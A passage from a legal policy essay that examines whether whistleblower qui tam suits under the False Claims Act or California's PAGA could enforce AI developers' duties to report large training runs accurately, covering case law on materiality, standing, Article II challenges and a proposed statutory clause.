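The 2025 figure for declined cases makes them look more productive than they usually are. Before 2025, they had supplied only about 10% of all qui tam recoveries. About $1.6 billion of the 2025 figure is a single judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson drug company, and The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the government has not collected any of that money. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports more than $2.8 billion in judgments still on appeal across three of the year's largest cases. Relators are paid only from money collected, which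 helps explain why their $44 million is under 2% of the total for declined cases.

### Whether the Act reaches a false training-run report

A developer that sends the Commerce Department a false compute total may commit a crime, but it isn't asking the government for money. The False Claims Act becomes relevant if the developer also sells to the government. Suppose a federal agency pays $20 million, in 12 monthly instalments, for a year's use of a model, and the contract requires the developer to report its training runs accurately. If the developer reports half its actual compute and keeps sending invoices, each invoice could be a false claim.

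The relator would have to meet the standard in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenage girl had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental-health clinic. Her parents alleged that unlicensed and unsupervised staff had treated her while the clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, as though the staff were qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a bill can be false because of what it omits, at least when it makes specific claims about the goods or services and the omission makes those claims misleading.

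The Court also held that the undisclosed violation must be material, meaning that it would naturally tend to influence the government's decision to pay, and called this standard "demanding". A contract term that makes accurate reporting a condition of payment does not prove materiality on its own. The relator's case is stronger if the agency usually refuses to pay over similar violations. If the agency pays in full despite knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

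A general promise to obey all applicable laws would therefore be a weak basis for a suit. The relator would have a stronger case if the agency had used the compute total to decide which security tests the model needed, and if the developer had to certify the figure with every invoice. Agencies could require this certification in their contracts without waiting for Congress to pass a reporting law. The closest existing cases are probably those over cybersecurity. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports continued action against contractors that knowingly violated cybersecurity requirements.

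The developer must also have acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed. The developer's belief could therefore decide a dispute over whether generating text during reinforcement learning counts towards the total. A developer that honestly used the lower count should not be liable, but one whose staff believed the higher count was right could be, even if its lawyers later found a reasonable argument for the lower one.

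The next difficulty is that the relator's reward depends on the damages. If the court found that the agency would have paid only $15 million for the model had it known the truth, the loss would be $5 million. Trebling that and adding the maximum penalty for 12 invoices gives about $15.3 million, of which the relator would receive between $2.3 million and $4.6 million. But if the model worked as promised and the true figure would not have changed the price, the damages might be zero. That would leave only the penalties, about $343,000. Even a 30% share of them would be about $103,000, compared with the $3.3 million that the insider in the earlier example needed to break even.

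Relators have also sued companies that receive no federal money, alleging "reverse false claims". The Act forbids these claims, in which someone hides or avoids an obligation to pay the government, such as a customs duty. A relator might argue that a developer that conceals a run is avoiding such an obligation, because it could be fined for the concealment. The argument would probably fail, because the Act defines an obligation as an "established duty" and the fine is only a possibility.

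In *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), an employee alleged that the chemical company had avoided penalties by not reporting gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a penalty nobody has yet imposed is not an obligation under the Act. The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer that hides a training run and has not yet been penalized for it.

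If Congress instead charged developers a fixed fee for each large run, a developer that hid a run would be avoiding an existing debt, and relators could sue under the False Claims Act. Even after trebling, a $670,000 fee would yield the relator at most about $600,000. The relator would also have to show that the developer knew it owed the fee.

### A clause written for reporting duties

Congress could instead let relators sue for the reporting penalty itself, so that they would not need to find a false invoice or a financial loss. A workable clause might have these terms:

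1. A developer that files no report, files a materially false one or fails to update it after later training owes the United States a penalty of 10% of the run's computing cost.
2. Anyone with direct knowledge of the run may file a sealed complaint that identifies the records likely to prove the violation.
3. The reporting agency has 30 days to check those records and may order a corrected report while the complaint is still under seal.
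4. The government then has 60 days to take over the case, decline it or ask the court to dismiss it.
5. The relator receives 20% of the penalty if the government takes over and 30% if it declines, but nothing if the relator planned the violation.
6. The court must approve any settlement, and no settlement may leave a false report uncorrected.

For the 58-day run in the earlier example, the relator's share of the $14 million penalty would be $2.8 million or $4.2 million. If the insider filed within the first four weeks, the 30-day check would end before the run did.

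The direct-knowledge rule and the single penalty for each run are there because of what happened under an older patent law. It let anyone sue a company for falsely marking a product as patented and keep half the penalty, which was up to $500 per offence. In *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* (2009), a federal appeals court held that every falsely marked article was a separate offence. Lawyers then filed hundreds of suits, many over expired patents on mass-produced goods. They needed no inside information because they could read the patent number off the product. Congress abolished these qui tam suits in 2011.

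### California's Private Attorneys General Act

California already lets employees recover penalties even when the state has lost no money. Under the Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA), an employee can sue for civil penalties that the state could have collected for breaches of the Labor Code, such as unpaid overtime or missed breaks. The employee first notifies the state's labour agency and the employer, and can sue if the agency does not take up the case within about two months.

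PAGA's one important weakness as a model is that the person who takes the risk may gain very little, because PAGA divides the employees' part of the penalty among all the workers affected. A False Claims Act relator, by contrast, keeps the relator's share. Under PAGA, the lawyers' fees are often what makes a case worth bringing.

In 2024, business groups withdrew a qualified ballot measure to replace PAGA after the legislature agreed to reform the law. The governor signed the reform on 1 July 2024. It raised the employees' share of penalties from 25% to 35%, but in return it generally requires the person suing to have suffered every violation in the suit. It also gives more employers a chance to correct violations. Most penalties are capped at 15% of the amount sought for employers that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving notice, and at 30% for those that take these steps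 within 60 days after it.

The caps would suit training-run reporting. A developer that regularly audited its compute totals but missed some later training might owe $2.1 million instead of $14 million. But a 30% share of the penalty would then fall to $630,000, so the reduction should not be available to a company that knowingly filed a false figure. The requirement that the person suing have suffered the violation would not work, because a false report to the state does not injure the engineer who discovers it.

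PAGA itself is little help in enforcing SB 53, because the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents are outside the Labor Code. Moving them into the code would not be enough, because PAGA excludes most breaches of posting, notice, filing and agency-reporting rules. The legislature added that exclusion within months of PAGA taking effect, after complaints about suits over trivial paperwork.

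The law might still apply to a large developer that never set up the anonymous internal channel, because that duty is in the Labor Code. At the default penalty of $100 per employee per pay period, a company with 50 covered employees and 26 pay periods in the year would owe $130,000. The employees' 35% share would come to $910 each.

### Standing under Stevens

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. A relator has usually lost nothing personally, and hoping for a share of the money doesn't count as an injury, just as betting on the outcome wouldn't. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), in which a former lawyer for a state agency accused the agency of overstating staff hours to obtain federal grants.

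The Court reasoned that the fraud had injured the United States, and that someone who receives part of another party's legal claim can sue over that party's injury. It treated the False Claims Act as assigning part of the government's claim to the relator, who therefore had standing. The Court also found support in the long history of qui tam suits in England and the early United States. The relator still lost, because the Court held that a state is not a "person" whom relators can sue under the Act.

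A reporting penalty raises a further doubt about standing, since a false FLOP figure may cost the government no money. The Court recognised in *Stevens*, however, that breaking federal law injures the government's sovereignty as well as its finances. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court applied that idea to bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. It held that the relator had standing because Congress had made the false marking unlawful and assigned him the government's claim. A clause that made false reports unlawful and assigned the resulting claims to relators should survive a challenge to standing, though the Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

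### The Article II challenge in Zafirov

*Stevens* left open whether qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they exaggerated patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join, and the defendants later raised the Article II question, arguing that she had no constitutional power to sue on the government's behalf.

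Their first argument relied on the Appointments Clause. It has four premises:

1. A person who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing position is an officer of the United States.
2. The President, a department head or a court must appoint every officer.
3. A relator exercises significant federal authority by prosecuting the government's claim.
4. The position of relator is a continuing one.

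Nobody appoints relators, so if all four premises are true, their suits are unconstitutional. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle accepted this argument in September 2024 and dismissed Zafirov's case, writing that she had "appointed herself".

On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously rejected the fourth premise. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) gives the court's reasons. A relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment, and is personal, so no successor can take it over. The court did not need to decide whether relators exercise significant authority.

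That unanswered question matters for the arguments the court sent back to the trial judge. These rely on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the President, and the Take Care Clause, which requires the President to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants argue that suing on the public's behalf is an exercise of executive power, that the President must control anyone who uses that power, and that relators choose their own targets and tactics without enough supervision. At the appeal hearing, defence lawyers called this an "outsourcing" of executive power, according to Mondaq's *FCA At A Crossroads*.

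The Justice Department defends the law, and told the court that relators can do nothing alone beyond filing a sealed complaint and that qui tam suits were routine in the early republic. The department can also step in later and end a case. The defendants' best reply is that the power to stop a suit is weaker than the power to direct it, particularly when officials may not have time to monitor more than a thousand new cases a year. The historical argument is probably the stronger defence, since the first Congresses passed qui tam laws soon after the Constitution took effect.

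For now, relators can keep suing. Every federal appeals court to rule on the question has upheld the Act, and the issues sent back in *Zafirov* appear to be undecided. But Justice Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett said the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case. Two Fifth Circuit judges expressed similar doubts in 2025. The Third Circuit heard the same challenge in Janssen's appeal in March 2026, but that case has since gone to mediation and could settle before a ruling. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* considers Supreme Court review of *Zafirov* less likely now because the appeals courts agree and part of the case is unfinished.

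Congress can reduce the constitutional risk to a new clause allowing private suits by keeping the government in control of them. The patent-marking law did not require complaints to be filed under seal and gave officials no express power to dismiss a suit. In *Unique Product Solutions v. Hy-Grade Valve* (2011), a federal judge in Ohio held that the law violated Article II because it lacked such controls.

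### What limits a state clause would face

A state law that let relators enforce SB 53 would avoid most of this dispute. Article II concerns the President's powers and does not control how California divides power among its own officials. State courts also set their own rules on standing. In *California Business & Industrial Alliance v. Becerra* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a claim that PAGA violated the state constitution's separation of powers.

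A developer might move the suit to federal court, where the ordinary standing rules would apply. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a PAGA plaintiff lacked federal standing for violations he had not personally suffered. It found that PAGA differed too much from a traditional qui tam law, partly because the state could not take over a suit once it had begun. California would therefore be wise to copy the False Claims Act's rules on intervention and give the relator a personal share of the recovery. If a federal court still found no standing, it would normally have to send the case back to state court.

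Federal preemption is a greater threat, because if a law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act displaced duties under SB 53, a relator could not sue over them.

### When the agency is unwilling

Qui tam suits are most attractive when officials have the evidence but don't want to use it, perhaps because the administration wants the country's leading AI companies to move quickly. Even then, the government keeps considerable control over the suit, as a recent case shows.

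Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported breaches of trial rules to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She filed a sealed False Claims Act suit in January 2021. The Justice Department declined to join the suit but later intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with requests for evidence. Willett (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, upheld the dismissal on 13 November.

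An administration could similarly argue that a suit over a training run conflicted with its AI policy or would expose defence work. Congress could limit dismissal to suits that were baseless or endangered national security, but reducing the government's control over suits would strengthen the Article II objection. A federal clause can therefore help more when an agency is short of staff than when it is determined to protect a developer. A state clause can limit dismissal more freely, and could give the power to dismiss to an elected attorney general who does not answer to the President.

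Jackson also lost her retaliation claim because she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in conduct the Act protects or that Ventavia knew of it. The Act protects efforts to stop false claims on the government, which may not include every complaint about broken rules. An engineer who tells a manager only that a FLOP figure is wrong could have the same difficulty, so a reporting clause should protect reports that a figure is wrong.

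Weak suits are the main drawback of letting relators proceed alone. Suppose a developer believes it has a 10% chance of losing a $14 million case, but expects to spend $3 million defending it. Fighting would cost it $4.4 million on average, so it would save money by settling for $2 million, and the relator would collect $600,000 from a claim that was probably wrong. The False Claims Act lets a court make a relator pay the defendant's legal costs for a clearly frivolous suit brought without the government, but many individuals could not afford to.

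The 30-day check would be a better filter. If the records showed that the run was well below the threshold, the agency could ask the court to dismiss the complaint before the developer had spent much on lawyers. Requiring judges to approve settlements would also help, though they may know little about training runs and both sides would be asking for approval. The agency should at least have to tell the court whether the corrected total is accurate.

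Developers would worry just as much about what a trial might reveal. Trade-secret immunity covers a relator's sealed filing, but the complaint usually becomes public if the government declines to take over the case, and the parties then exchange evidence. Rivals would like to see a developer's token count and training schedule, so the developer might settle even a weak case to keep them private.

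Courts already limit who may see trade secrets, and the disputed fact in these cases is unusually narrow. A neutral expert could inspect the logs at the developer's offices and tell the court whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP, without putting the parameter count or the data in the public record. In a case about a false figure, the expert would have to disclose a little more, perhaps the true total to the nearest 10^25 FLOP. If the run was part of classified work, the government could refuse to release the evidence, and the suit might have to end.

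Litigation would rarely finish in time to affect the model. Jackson's case took almost six years to reach its latest ruling, and Zafirov's is back in the trial court after seven. Officials can use the sealed complaint sooner, because they learn the names of the logs and of the people who can explain them on the day the relator files. If the training run is still under way, getting a corrected report within 30 days would be more useful than collecting a penalty in 2033.
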